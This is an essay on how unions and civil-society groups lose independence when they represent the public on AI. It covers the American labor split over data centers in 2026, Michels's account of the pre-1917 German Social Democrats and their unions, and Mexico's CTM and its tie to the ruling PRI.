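# How worker and civil society bodies lose independence when they represent the public on AI

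## Who speaks for the people AI affects, and what independence means

Trade unions, charities, professional associations and campaign groups often act as intermediaries, speaking for a group of people to a government, a company or a political party. The people an intermediary claims to represent are its constituency, which may be much larger than its membership. A nurses' union, for example, may claim to speak not only for its dues-paying members but also for patients, or for nurses in hospitals with no union. Artificial intelligence (AI) has given these organizations much new work, because most people whose jobs, schools or electricity bills it affects have no other way to reach those who build and regulate it.

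Intermediaries take part in AI policy in four main ways. First, they advise lawmakers who consult them. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland brought union leaders into the drafting of a 2026 bill on how data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, should get and pay for their power (Plautz, 2026, *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*). Second, they sit on standards committees that settle technical rules, as European unions and consumer groups do under the European Union's AI law. Third, some sign contracts with AI companies. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), the umbrella body for construction unions, has a memorandum with OpenAI, and the first data center under it, in Michigan, should employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices, according to NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement*. The American Federation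 of Teachers runs a training academy with AI companies' money. Fourth, they campaign. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored bills on AI in the workplace that the state's governor signed on September 30, 2026.

Intermediaries all depend to some degree on others for money, recognition or access. A party, company, donor or agency that an intermediary depends on in this way is its patron. Google, for instance, has granted $10 million to a union-backed program that trains electricians (Levy, 2026, *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*), and union officials who hope for a second grant have a reason to stay on good terms with Google. Independence is an intermediary's ability to oppose a patron when the intermediary's constituents' interests require it. Capture means that its positions follow the patron's interests rather than the constituents'.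 Patrons sometimes achieve capture by co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into a decision-making body to gain their support or disarm their opposition. But those outsiders can also change the body's decisions, so membership in the body is not by itself evidence of capture.

### Delegates, trustees and compromise

A representative can be seen as a delegate, who should find out what people want and do it, or as a trustee, who should use their own judgment to serve people even when they would have chosen otherwise. Edmund Burke gave the best-known statement of the trustee view in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament, that he would be betraying them if he sacrificed his judgment to their opinion. He then supported freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics, both unpopular in the city. The voters could still remove him, and he gave up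 the seat in 1780 when defeat looked certain.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), concluded that neither view works alone, because someone who only relays instructions is a messenger and someone who ignores people's wishes altogether is more like a guardian. She argued that representatives should act in the interests of the people they represent and stay responsive to them. Representatives may depart from those people's wishes, but only for a reason that is based on the people's interests and that they can explain.

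A union negotiator whose members want no AI monitoring at work might settle for advance notice and a human review of any discipline. The negotiator has failed as a strict delegate, but may have done well as a trustee if nothing better was on offer. Neither standard settles whether the company has captured the union, which depends on what produced the settlement. One test is to imagine that the company's interests had changed while the members' stayed the same. If the union's position would have changed with the company's, that looks like capture; otherwise the union was bargaining, and a body that never bargained would win very little. Rob Bair, president of the Pennsylvania Building and Construction Trades Council, made the case for bargaining to Levy, saying that communities facing a data center should work out what they need, such as changes to the plans or millions of dollars for local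 schools, and ask the tech company for it. This advice is reasonable as long as those communities could still say no.

### How independence wears away, and what protects it

Research on older organizations describes three processes that erode independence. One is the union-party alliance, a lasting exchange in which a union gives a party votes, money or restraint, such as fewer strikes, and gets policy, posts or legal privileges in return. The alliance often benefits union members at first. It threatens the union's independence later, once union leaders hold party posts or rely on privileges the party could withdraw, because they then stand to lose personally if they oppose the party.

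Goal displacement occurs when another aim, often an organization's own survival or growth, replaces its stated purpose. It can happen without corruption. A charity with forty staff has to make payroll, so a position that endangers its largest grant starts to look irresponsible, even if that position serves the purpose the charity was founded for.

Leadership entrenchment means that members can no longer realistically vote the incumbents out. Incumbents usually control the staff, the newspaper and the convention agenda, while a challenger starts with none of them. Robert Michels, who studied the German Social Democrats before the First World War, called the outcome oligarchy, meaning that a small group of leaders rules a formally democratic organization.

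Constituents can defend themselves in two ways, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit is leaving an organization or moving to a rival. Voice is complaining from inside, in a meeting, by petition or by running against the incumbent. The chance of exit strengthens voice because leaders listen harder to critics who could leave, but actual exit can weaken it because the people who care most about quality tend to go first. Hirschman's starting case was the Nigerian railway, which lost its most demanding customers to trucks. With those customers gone and the state covering the losses, the railway's managers had little reason to improve the service.

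### Four tests of independence

Nobody can look into a union president's head and see whose interests moved her. Outsiders can observe four things, though each can mislead.

If a body has refused its patron something important that the patron wanted, and risked punishment by doing so, that is strong evidence of independence. The absence of such a refusal is much weaker evidence of dependence. The body and its patron may simply agree, or the body's leaders may quietly drop any demand the patron would dislike, and outsiders can't tell which is happening. Refusing other people doesn't show independence from the patron either. In Colorado, state senator Cathy Kipp wrote tax incentives into her data center bill to win over the unions, but they opposed it anyway, according to Plautz. Because Kipp, a Democrat, wanted to restrict data centers, the unions' opposition doesn't show whether they would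 refuse a company that builds them.

One can also compare a body's positions with its constituents' views, but those views are hard to measure. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports on a poll in Ohio by the American Infrastructure Alliance, a coalition of companies and unions that promotes data centers. The poll found that 67 percent of respondents had an unfavorable opinion of data centers and 18 percent a favorable one, but the numbers flipped when the centers came with pledges to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue. Whoever writes the question therefore has a lot of influence over which answer counts as public opinion. Leaders also help to form the views they later follow. Joe Zahorik, political director of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), told a union conference that candidates and members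 were coming to the union about data centers, and that "this puts us in a position to steer the message," according to the IBEW's *'Essential to the Future of AI'* (2026). Close agreement between leaders and members could therefore mean that the leaders have listened to members or persuaded them. A gap between their views may be honest trusteeship, if the leaders can give the kind of explanation Pitkin had in mind.

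Another test of independence is whether constituents can remove their leaders. On paper they nearly always can, so it is more informative to ask whether an incumbent has recently lost or come close to losing. It also matters who votes. At the June 2026 convention of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, delegates re-elected president Liz Shuler and a slate of 55 vice presidents, as the sheet metal workers' union SMART (2026) reported. The nearly 15 million workers in the federation's unions did not vote directly. A re-election can mean that voters are content or that the incumbent had no realistic challenger. Even leaders who could easily be voted out may be captured if every plausible successor would need the same patron.

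The last test is whether constituents could join a rival body instead. Being formally free to leave can make little practical difference. Under American labor law, a recognized union bargains for everyone in the workplace unit, so a worker who resigns from it still works under its contract. A rival may also depend on the same patron for money. Both this test and the removal test work only for members, and a constituency often includes people who never joined.

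### The American split over data centers

American unions' dispute over data centers, well under way by autumn 2026, shows how much that last point can matter. In a national survey of 1,320 adults that June and July, 61 percent opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent in the spring, and 14 percent supported them, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). By summer, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were opposed. New York's governor imposed a statewide moratorium in July. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed pausing all new data center construction nationwide until AI safeguards were in place.

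On September 28 the American Infrastructure Alliance (2026) announced itself as the first nationwide coalition of labor and business on the subject. Its backers include OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone, the Blackstone-owned data center operator QTS and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Nichols named five unions as members: the IBEW, the plumbers and pipefitters (the United Association, or UA), SMART, the insulators and the iron workers. The alliance has 20 member organizations and a budget in the millions, according to *Coalition of AI giants, labor unions proposes uniform guardrails* (Gerber, 2026). It is starting in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina.

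The alliance offers to support rules that require large users to pay their own electricity costs, new sites to meet clear environmental standards, and companies to make enforceable commitments on costs, water use and community benefits. In return, it hopes state and local officials will avoid moratoriums. Opposition in Indiana shows why the companies want this deal. Gerber reported that at least 24 counties there had passed moratoriums and three had banned data centers outright. In the alliance's own August survey, nearly three in four residents opposed new construction.

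Data centers attract the unions because they provide a lot of work. They account for only 2.3 percent of American construction spending, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), but that spending is concentrated in particular trades and places. According to the IBEW, electrical subcontractors receive between 45 and 70 percent of the cost of building a typical data center. A spokesman for the IBEW's Local 26, around Washington, D.C., told Levy that data centers account for at least half of members' hours. The UA's president, Mark McManus, said that an internal survey had found his members on more than 90 percent of the country's data center projects and that membership was at a record high. The sheet metal workers, insulators and iron workers also stand to gain, because they supply the ductwork, pipe insulation and structural steel.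 In central Ohio, an official of the local building trades council said data centers made up 40 percent or more of members' hours across the trades.

People who move from one building site to the next depend on those hours. Todd Vachon, who directs a labor education program at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that construction workers count on the union to connect them to jobs, and that when nothing is being built they live on unemployment benefits until those run out. Jason Shedlock of the Maine building trades objected to legislators who dismissed the work as temporary, telling Plautz that construction "is about a string of temporary jobs."

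McManus answered the charge that unions had got too close to rich companies by saying that if his union refused to build data centers, "the data centers would still be getting built." He is probably right that withholding labor wouldn't stop construction, since a contractors' association estimates that roughly a third of the data center workforce is union, and companies could hire from the rest. But his argument is weaker when applied to politics, because the building trades do seem able to stop laws that would restrict construction. Union opposition helped defeat bills regulating data centers in Illinois and Pennsylvania in 2026, according to Plautz, and Kipp said her Colorado bill "was never going to get through without labor support."

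Other unions' members have different things at stake, and the unions do not divide neatly into two camps. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) contrasted the trades with the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union. Its president, Sean O'Brien, wants to keep robotaxis and autonomous trucks off the road unless they carry a human "safety operator." That would limit AI and protect driving jobs, but it does not address data centers. National Nurses United did endorse the Sanders bill. Its co-president Jamie Brown said hospital executives were using AI to push unsafe staffing levels and to replace nurses' clinical judgment. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) also endorsed the bill, complaining that universities were signing multimillion-dollar AI contracts with no defined educational use. The American Federation of Teachers, with which the AAUP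 is affiliated, declined to endorse it. Its president, Randi Weingarten, told reporters that the union wanted safeguards and was "deferring to the AFL-CIO" on the rest.

The AFL-CIO has to hold all of these unions together, except the Teamsters, who left in 2005. It presses states to restrict AI that monitors workers or makes health care decisions without human oversight. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported that its June convention passed a resolution telling politicians they could stand with Big Tech's drive for profit or with working people, but not both. The convention also demanded union labor on data centers and asked tech companies to pay their share of energy and water costs. When Mueller, of the news site Semafor, suggested that Shuler would not support a moratorium, she answered "No." Michael Coleman, whose sheet metal workers joined the alliance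 with OpenAI three months later, is one of the federation's 55 vice presidents. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, thought the resolution fell short. This could be a sign of capture, but it could just as well be that a federation whose affiliates disagree, and can leave, tends to settle on positions that none of them will leave over.

The four tests give a similarly mixed picture of the building trades. On moratoriums the companies and the electricians want the same thing, so the unions have had no reason to refuse the companies anything. Their willingness to refuse would be easier to judge when a company tries to build without union labor, as Meta has, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). Hours and apprenticeships are good evidence of members' interests but only indirect evidence of their views, since an electrician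 can want the work and still dread the power bill. Still, the leaders are winning work for their members, which is what construction unions exist to do, and members can vote on the officers of their locals. All of this can be explained without assuming that the companies have captured the unions.

The building trades still don't represent the public, or even everyone who builds data centers, since about two in three of those workers are outside the unions. The public includes people who will live next to the data centers. Levy reports that union members at a council meeting in Joliet, Illinois, sat in the front row with signs reading "vote yes for union jobs," and that a speaker named Alicia Morales complained that they had bullied people on the way in. Levy also reports that in Hobart, Indiana, a local iron workers' president thanked the council for "being the adults in the room" and said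 that most people there did not understand taxes or business. The residents at those meetings could not vote in the unions or resign from them.

Unions do have some claim to speak for the wider public. In a poll by the AFL-CIO and the research group Data for Progress, summarized in The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*, voters trusted the labor movement far more than employers to protect them from AI's harms at work. The AFL-CIO's call for regulation also matches the view of the 68 percent of Americans who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that government had done too little to regulate AI. But trusting unions on workplace surveillance does not mean trusting them on where to build a data center. Nor is opposing a local data center the same as supporting a national moratorium, so the nurses cannot claim to speak for the whole 61 percent.

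Officials who consult only one of these groups will hear mostly about its concerns. When Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, drew up data center standards with union leaders, the terms included workforce training plans, prevailing wages and at least 200 construction jobs per project. Kate Andrias, a Columbia law professor who has written on unions and infrastructure, told Plautz that a data center could provide good union jobs and still raise questions about its effects on the community and the environment. She wants residents' groups and other organizations of working people included from the start, alongside the building trades.

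## The German Social Democrats and their unions, 1890 to 1917

The best-known account of how leaders escape their members' control concerns the Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD), the largest socialist party in the world before the First World War. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck banned most socialist activity from 1878 to 1890, but socialists could still sit in the Reichstag, the national parliament. Their vote grew from about 312,000 in 1881 to 1.4 million in 1890 and 3 million in 1903, nearly a third of the total.

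In 1891 the party adopted a program at Erfurt that kept revolutionary and reformist socialists together. Half of it was a Marxist forecast that capitalism would give way to social ownership, and the other half was a list of reforms to win in the meantime, such as the eight-hour day. The historian Carl Schorske describes the program in *German Social Democracy, 1905-1917* (1955) as a compromise that could last only while nobody had a real chance to make a revolution.

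Socialists had founded the "Free" trade unions in the 1860s, mainly to recruit for the party. In 1893 Carl Legien, who chaired the unions' national committee, the General Commission, still called them the party's "recruiting schools." Then came a long boom. Both organizations grew quickly, according to Schorske's figures, but the unions outgrew the party. They paid members who were on strike, sick or out of work, and gave them legal advice. In 1905 the unions took in 27 million marks, more than thirty times what the party's treasury received the next year.

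| | 1900 | 1906 | 1912 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union members | over 600,000 | 1,689,709 | 2,530,000 |
| Party members | no count | 384,327 | at least 778,308 (1911) |
| Party income, in marks | 249,582 (11 months) | 810,917 | 1,697,630 |
| Paid local party secretaries | no count | 27 (1907) | 84 |

The party's paid staff was small and new. Until 1905 most local branches relied on a volunteer agent, and the party did not know how many members it had. Friedrich Ebert, a former saddler and saloon-keeper, joined the national executive that year. He found an office with no telephone or typewriter, where the older men burned incoming letters, a habit from the years of persecution. He built a network of regional and local secretaries, most of them appointed and paid by the executive, with a starting salary of 2,000 marks a year.

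### Michels's argument, step by step

Robert Michels, a sociologist and pupil of Max Weber, was an active member of the SPD from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). He thought the party cared too much about seats in parliament and too little about mass action. In *Political Parties* (1911), he tried to explain why only a few people ran a party so committed to democracy.

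His argument began with the size of workers' organizations. Workers are weak alone and get their strength from numbers, so they have to organize. But ten thousand members cannot regularly meet in one hall, and no speaker could make himself heard if they did, so they have to delegate.

At first, workers' organizations closely control their delegates. Michels described leagues of Italian farm workers in which a chief needed four-fifths of the vote to win office, and a negotiator needed a written mandate signed by every member before discussing wages. Some early English unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot. Michels argued that such methods stop working once the job requires public speaking and specialized knowledge.

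Full-time officials replaced the volunteers. The SPD's early local agents had kept their ordinary jobs and lived like their workmates. In 1906 the party opened a school in Berlin to train officials. Of 141 students whom Michels classified, 52 already worked for the labor movement, 49 found jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual labor. He thought those 40 tended to resent going back. He wrote that such schools were unintentionally widening the gulf between leaders and members.

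Officials also come to control most of what a challenger would need, including the money and the party newspapers. They know the organization's business, while members get summary reports. A delegate who has held a post for years seems to have a moral right to it, and removing him starts to look like an insult.

In Michels's account, most members let this happen because they are indifferent or grateful. Few of them go to meetings, and many revere the leaders who do the work. He noted that Saxon workers had replaced their pictures of Martin Luther with pictures of August Bebel, the SPD's chairman.

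The last step in Michels's argument concerns the officials' livelihoods. He compared a party career to the Church, which had long given clever peasants a way up. An official who would have to return to the workbench if the police closed the party has a strong reason not to provoke the police. Preserving the organization, once a means to socialism, becomes the aim. Later sociologists studied this as goal displacement. Weber had predicted something similar in 1907. He said that if Germany's rulers stopped shutting socialists out of public life, it would turn out that "the state is conquering Social Democracy."

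Michels called the whole process the iron law of oligarchy. His figures on the party school are good evidence that the movement offered careers, but not that those careers changed how people acted. Evidence of that would have to come from a dispute in which protecting the organization meant giving up something members had voted for. The party had such a dispute while Michels was still a member.

### The mass-strike dispute

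A political mass strike is a stoppage across many industries to win or defend a right such as the vote. Belgian workers tried one in 1902. In January 1905 mass strikes spread through Russia as revolution broke out there. That same month, coal miners in Germany's Ruhr basin walked out against the wishes of all four miners' unions. The miners went back to work after a month with no concessions. About 508,000 German workers took part in strikes or lockouts in 1905, more than in the whole of the 1890s. Rosa Luxemburg, the leading theorist of the party's left, took the Ruhr strike as proof that workers would act with or without their leaders.

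The union leaders were more worried than inspired. Employers had also organized and were answering strikes with mass lockouts meant to empty the unions' treasuries. Of all the money the unions had spent on strikes in sixteen years, they spent 29 percent in 1905 alone. At the union congress in Cologne that May, the masons' leader Theodor Bömelburg warned that a general strike would exhaust the unions and let employers impose their terms. "To develop our organizations further, we need peace in the labor movement," he said. A large majority agreed that the general strike was not open to discussion.

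This sounds like Michels's official who protects the organization for its own sake, but Bömelburg was also making a point about members' interests, since strikers go hungry when their union runs out of money. The quarrel was not only about money. According to *Richtungsgewerkschaft und gewerkschaftliche Autonomie 1890-1914*, a study of the unions' autonomy, Legien and Luxemburg agreed about what a mass strike would be, but he rejected it for the same reason she favored it.

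Many union members objected to the Cologne decision. Protesters in Stuttgart held a large demonstration, the Leipzig metalworkers condemned the decision, and delegates attacked it from the floor of the miners' congress. In September 1905 the party held its own congress at Jena, where Bebel spoke for three and a half hours and carried a resolution that went against the unions. In it, delegates declared that the whole working class had a duty to resist attacks on its rights with every means it had. They named a mass work stoppage as one of the most effective weapons, "under certain circumstances," for defending the vote and the right to organize, or for winning a new basic right.

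So the leaders of a large organization had given in to pressure from below, which is hard to explain with Michels's theory. The same congress revised the party's rules, placing local and regional officers more firmly under the executive. *August Bebel* (1905), an English account from that autumn, skipped the new rules as "mainly of local interest." The rules helped Ebert build his network, and the left, which still trusted the executive, did not object to them.

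Several German states had restricted voting rights or were planning to, and the protests that winter tested the Jena policy. Crowds marched in Saxony, and thousands of workers joined a demonstration strike in Hamburg. The executive grew nervous. On February 16, 1906, it met the General Commission in secret and promised to "try to prevent" a mass strike "as much as possible." If one broke out anyway, the party would lead and fund it alone, and the unions would agree only not to undermine it. Five months after Jena, the party's leaders had given up most of what the delegates had voted for. They hid the meeting because they expected the left to protest, but the terms leaked through the press of some small radical unions.

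The next party congress, at Mannheim that September, had to settle whether the party or the unions were in charge. Karl Kautsky, the party's chief theorist, proposed that members be bound by party decisions in their union work. Even one of his opponents expected him to win narrowly. At the last moment the executive adopted the harmless part of his proposal, about filling the unions with the spirit of Social Democracy, and left out the part about obedience. Debate closed before the left could respond. The delegates passed the amended version by 386 votes to 5, according to *Socialists in Congress*, a newspaper cable from Berlin.

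Under the SPD's 1906 resolution, if the party executive thought a mass strike necessary, it had to contact the unions' General Commission and take every step needed for the strike to succeed. On matters that affected party and unions equally, the two leaderships were to seek agreement. Luxemburg compared the arrangement to a peasant wife proposing to her husband that he decide whenever they agreed and she decide whenever they didn't. The resolution did not use the word "veto", but the party could not stage a mass strike without the unions, so Schorske concludes that union leaders could now block one by withholding their consent.

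The unions began as recruiters for the party and became something like its patron. The party's leaders did evade a decision of their own congress, but they gave way to union leaders who represented more than four times as many workers as the party did, so this was not simply a case of leaders overriding members.

### War credits and the split of 1917

On July 25, 1914, the SPD executive called for mass demonstrations against the approaching war, and supporters held them across Germany. On August 4, the party's deputies voted unanimously for war credits, the borrowing that would pay for the war.

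Much of what happened in between fits Michels's argument. Military rule was coming, and the leaders expected the authorities to suppress the party if it resisted. On July 30 the executive sent Ebert and a colleague to Zurich with the party's treasury. Around the same time, union leaders asked the interior ministry what would happen to their organizations, and officials told them they had nothing to fear "provided that you make no difficulties for us." On August 2, before the party had decided anything, the unions called off every strike and suspended strike pay for the duration of the war. About a quarter of the SPD's deputies were union officials.

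Deputies also had motives besides fear for the organization. They dreaded a Russian victory and expected to lose working-class support if they opposed the war. Some were also tired of being outcasts. Konrad Haenisch, a radical editor who had spent years fighting party officials, later described his relief at joining in the patriotic singing with a clear conscience. In the deputies' private meeting on August 3, fourteen opposed the war credits, but they kept party discipline and voted with the rest the next day. Hugo Haase, one of the fourteen, read out the party's statement of support. Between twenty and thirty supporters of the credits had agreed to break discipline if they lost the vote in the private meeting.

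The government rewarded this cooperation. Union officials gained influence on boards that ran labor exchanges, settled disputes and helped disabled veterans. Ministers consulted the party's deputies, and officers took them on tours of the front. This co-optation gave the unions some say over matters their members cared about, but because they had given up the strike, they had few ways to enforce their demands.

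During the war, party members who disagreed with the leadership lost ways to challenge it. On August 5, 1914, the leadership postponed the annual congress indefinitely. Where its supporters controlled local branches, as in much of Hamburg, they rarely called membership meetings. In October 1916 the executive seized *Vorwärts*, the newspaper of the Berlin organization, which opposed the executive's policy. Before the war, party discipline had mostly meant carrying out the congress's decisions. Schorske points out that leaders now punished deputies who followed its earlier decisions against supporting the government.

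By then food was short and wages were falling behind prices. Twenty deputies voted openly against the war credits in December 1915, and the majority expelled the dissidents from the party's parliamentary group the following March. When the opposition held a conference in January 1917, the party council ruled that the opposition's members had left the party by doing so, and mass expulsions followed. At Easter the opposition founded the Independent Social Democratic Party. Schorske estimates that about three-fifths of the new party's local organizations had come over from the old party intact. Members in those places had kept enough control of their branches to leave together.

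### Did the members want something else?

Michels's theory can suggest both that leaders gain power over members and that they use it to do what members don't want. The evidence for the first claim is strong. SPD congresses gave small-town districts far more delegates per member than the cities, where most members lived. In 1911 the districts with at least 8,000 members had 52 percent of the membership but 27 percent of the delegates. The imbalance was greater in the Württemberg state party, where Stuttgart's 8,659 members had 43 delegates and 723 members in small rural branches had 49. The SPD demanded proportional representation for the Reichstag, but in 1905 its executive resisted it within the party. Georg von Vollmar, speaking for the leadership, objected that the industrial centers would always predominate. The executive accepted a partial reform in 1909, when it already had its network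 of officials in place.

The evidence that leaders betrayed the members is much more mixed. Far more workers joined the unions, which offered practical help, than joined the party. In 1913 the party congress took roll-call votes on a more aggressive policy of mass action and on a tax to pay for armaments. Of the 96 smallest district organizations represented, 86 sided with the cautious executive on both. Schorske thinks these votes reflected what small-town members believed, since joining the party at all was a bold step there. According to *Die Massenstreikdebatte 1905/06* (Annerfelt, 2020), Legien told the unions' congress in 1899 that organized workers did not want the great collapse that revolutionaries looked forward to. Legien was a leader speaking for the members, but the growth of his unions gives his claim some support.

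The big cities' votes are harder to interpret. Nine large organizations that had backed radical motions on the mass strike in 1906 or 1910 voted with the executive in 1913. Their members may have changed their minds, or local officials concerned about their careers may have got the delegates to support the executive. Schorske suspects the officials had a large influence, but says that only detailed local studies could settle the matter.

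Opinion also changed with events. The Ruhr miners of 1905 were more militant than their leaders. In the last days of July 1914, patriotic crowds in Berlin outdid the party's peace rallies, but two years later hungry workers went on strike to protest the imprisonment of Karl Liebknecht, the first deputy to vote against the war credits. The party never put the Mannheim agreement or the credits to a vote of all its members, so nobody knows whether they would have approved either.

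I think it is hard to reach a single verdict on the leaders from this evidence, because the members disagreed with one another. Before the war, a large share of them, and probably most union members, seem to have wanted roughly the moderation they got. The secret pact of 1906 and the closing of the congresses after 1914 are harder to defend, because in both cases the leaders avoided giving members the kind of explanation that Pitkin asked of representatives.

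### Is it a law?

Schorske admired Michels's study but doubted that paid officials always make a party cautious. He pointed out that communist parties outside the communist countries also built hierarchies of paid officials, and these did not become attached to the existing order. The effect depended on what the officials were hired to do. Ebert hired his to win members and elections, mostly between 1906 and 1909, when the radical mood had faded, and he needed people whom no faction would object to. These officials wanted peace within the party, and since most demands for change came from the left, they drifted to the right. In 1913 the few small districts that voted with the radicals were all in regions where radicals ran the party organization, which suggests that the organization could help radicals as well as their opponents.

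The sociologist Darcy Leach raised a related problem in *The Iron Law of What Again?* (2005). If oligarchy means that an organization has grown conservative or lost sight of its goals, the term can't cover a radical group controlled by a few people. If it means a formal hierarchy, it excludes cliques that rule without holding office. Leach proposed defining oligarchy as a concentration of illegitimate power held by an entrenched minority. Under that definition, Bömelburg's victory at Cologne is weak evidence of oligarchy because he argued his case openly and won a vote, while the secret pact is better evidence.

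Thomas Diefenbach disputed Michels's claim that oligarchy is inevitable in a 2019 article, *Why Michels' 'Iron Law of Oligarchy' Is Not an Iron Law*. According to Lassila, Kimppa and colleagues (2020), he split Michels's case into six arguments, beginning with the claims that organization requires specialists and that leaders must come from among them. The second claim does not follow from the first. A union needs someone who understands labor law, but it can hire a lawyer and leave decisions to elected members who serve limited terms.

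Critics also complain that Michels chose his evidence to suit his thesis. He concentrated on socialist parties and unions because, if even the groups most devoted to equality end up with oligarchs, others probably will too. The SPD is therefore a good case for showing that oligarchy can arise where people least want it, but showing that it always arises would require looking just as hard for organizations that escaped it, such as the American printers' union. Tim Christiaens, a philosopher at Tilburg University, cites a review of worker-owned and other democratic firms in which only 9.5 percent had definitely degenerated into ordinary hierarchies, while 63.5 percent had resisted or recovered. Cooperatives may avoid oligarchy more easily than other organizations, however. Michels himself thought their members were unusually well placed to govern, because they all know the trade.

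Christiaens nonetheless offers the best defense of Michels, that he was describing one side of a recurring struggle. At the end of *Political Parties*, Michels wrote that new accusers keep rising against leaders who have betrayed democracy, then join the old ruling class and face accusers of their own. He expected this "cruel game" to go on without end, but he thought it would be a mistake to give up on popular rule. Michels made this reading harder to accept by joining Mussolini's Fascist party in the 1920s. Parts of the book also count against it, because elsewhere he called oligarchy the "inevitable product" of organization. The defense works only if "law" means a strong tendency that members can resist.

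Even that weaker claim is useful. Writing about Michels's relevance today, Tolbert and Hiatt complain that recent research tends to treat an organization like a single person with one set of aims, and so neglects whose preferences drive its decisions. Anyone who asked only what "the SPD" wanted in February 1906 would have missed the secret meeting.

The Independents of 1917 fit Michels's "new accusers" well. Their party broke up in 1920, and most of its members joined the Communists, who later built a centralized hierarchy of paid officials.

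## Mexican unions and the ruling party, from the 1930s to the contract votes of 2019 to 2023

German union leaders could block their party because they represented far more workers than it did. In Mexico the party was the stronger partner because it also ran the government. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), under its present name and two earlier ones, held the presidency from 1929 to 2000. Its main labor ally was the Confederation of Mexican Workers (CTM), which brings together unions from many industries.

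Murillo (2000), in *From Populism to Neoliberalism*, traces the alliance between unions and the ruling party to the Mexican Revolution, when unions formed six battalions to fight for Venustiano Carranza. In 1919 they set up a Labor Party that backed the next two elected presidents. The unions were too weak to win much from private employers, but in return for their political support they got government posts and favorable labor laws. President Lázaro Cárdenas promoted the founding of the Confederation of Mexican Workers (CTM) in 1936. Two years later he reorganized the ruling party and gave unions a formal place in it.

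The CTM then delivered votes and campaign workers and kept wage demands within limits the government could accept. In return, its leaders received seats in Congress and other posts, and its unions received legal recognition. Some unions also got control over jobs, such as the oil workers' union, which could decide whom the state oil company hired and collected fees on suppliers' contracts. Workers in the favored unions got social benefits and steadier employment. Fidel Velázquez led the CTM for most of the period from 1941 until his death in 1997.

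### How the law protected leaders from members

Mexican union leaders had the advantages over members that Michels described, and the law gave them three more.

The first was state registration. Newly elected union officers had to register with the labor authorities before they could legally act for the union, so an official could keep a winner out of office by refusing the registration. This power outlasted the PRI's rule. In 2006, under a president from a rival party, the labor ministry withdrew recognition from Napoleón Gómez Urrutia, the head of the miners' union, and recognized an opponent in his place.

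Many contracts also contained an exclusion clause. Maquila Solidarity Network's *Employer Obligations After a CBA Has Been Terminated* (2026) explains that this clause required the employer to dismiss any worker who resigned or was expelled from the union. Unions in other countries have defended similar rules as a way to stop people from benefiting from a contract without paying for it. But in a union whose leaders did not answer to members, a worker could lose her job for using either of Hirschman's remedies, exit or voice.

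The third tool was the protection contract, a collective agreement that an employer signs with a friendly union without the workers' involvement, and often without their knowledge. The union collects dues, and the employer is protected from unions that might make real demands, because a rival first has to take the contract away from the union that holds it.

Workers who wanted to challenge such a contract had to go to a labor board made up of government, employer and union representatives. The union seats often went to leaders who held protection contracts themselves, according to the *Report* (2023) of the Independent Mexico Labor Expert Board, which the U.S. Congress created to monitor Mexican labor reform. Eight board members signed the analysis, and three others wrote a separate statement.

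### What the CTM accepted after 1982

In 1982, Mexico ran out of money to pay its foreign debts. Two PRI presidents, Miguel de la Madrid and then Carlos Salinas, cut public spending, sold state companies and opened the country to imports. They also held down wages to slow inflation. According to Murillo, real wages in manufacturing fell by almost 40 percent between 1982 and 1988. They rose somewhat under Salinas, who governed until 1994, but did not return to their 1982 level.

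CTM leaders complained bitterly but never mobilized workers against any of this, as Katrina Burgess (2004) recounts in *Parties and Unions in the New Global Economy*. They signed anti-inflation pacts with business and the government. They helped companies restructure in return for control over contracts, supported the free trade agreement with the United States and Canada, and campaigned for PRI candidates.

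The CTM won only one important concession from Salinas, who wanted to change the federal labor code but left it alone. The CTM did resist its patron here, but it is hard to say whose interests this served, because the code protected workers against dismissal and also gave the union leaders their legal privileges.

The CTM's restraint may have cost its members less than the wage figures suggest. Burgess thinks no union federation in Mexico, Spain or Venezuela was strong enough to stop its government's reforms. Venezuelan unions called a general strike, but real industrial wages there still fell 35 percent between 1989 and 1993. However, other Mexican unions that cooperated with Salinas got much more in return than the CTM did.

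### Murillo's two kinds of competition

Murillo compared Mexico with Venezuela and Argentina, where presidents from parties long allied with unions also turned to market reforms around 1989. Unions reacted very differently, even within one country or industry. She developed a theory to explain these differences and expanded it into a book in 2001.

Murillo assumes that union leaders want to keep their posts, whatever else they want. Leaders who belong to the governing party would rather cooperate with it, because they trust it and expect favors. But market reforms hurt many of their members, and activists from other parties can accuse the leaders of selling out. If those activists have a chance of winning the next union election, the leaders have a reason to strike, even when striking is not the best way to bargain. Murillo calls this rivalry partisan competition.

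Union competition means that several unions are trying to represent the same workers. Each can promise the government less, since it controls only part of the workforce, and the government can reward whichever union asks for least. Unlike partisan competition, which affects whether a union fights, union competition affects whether it gets anything, by fighting or otherwise.

| | One party's activists lead, without serious rivals | Activists from several parties compete to lead |
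|---|---|---|
| **One union represents the workers** | Cooperation: the union holds back and wins concessions | Opposition: the union protests and wins concessions |
| **Several unions compete for the workers** | Subordination: the unions hold back and win little | Resistance: the unions protest and win little |

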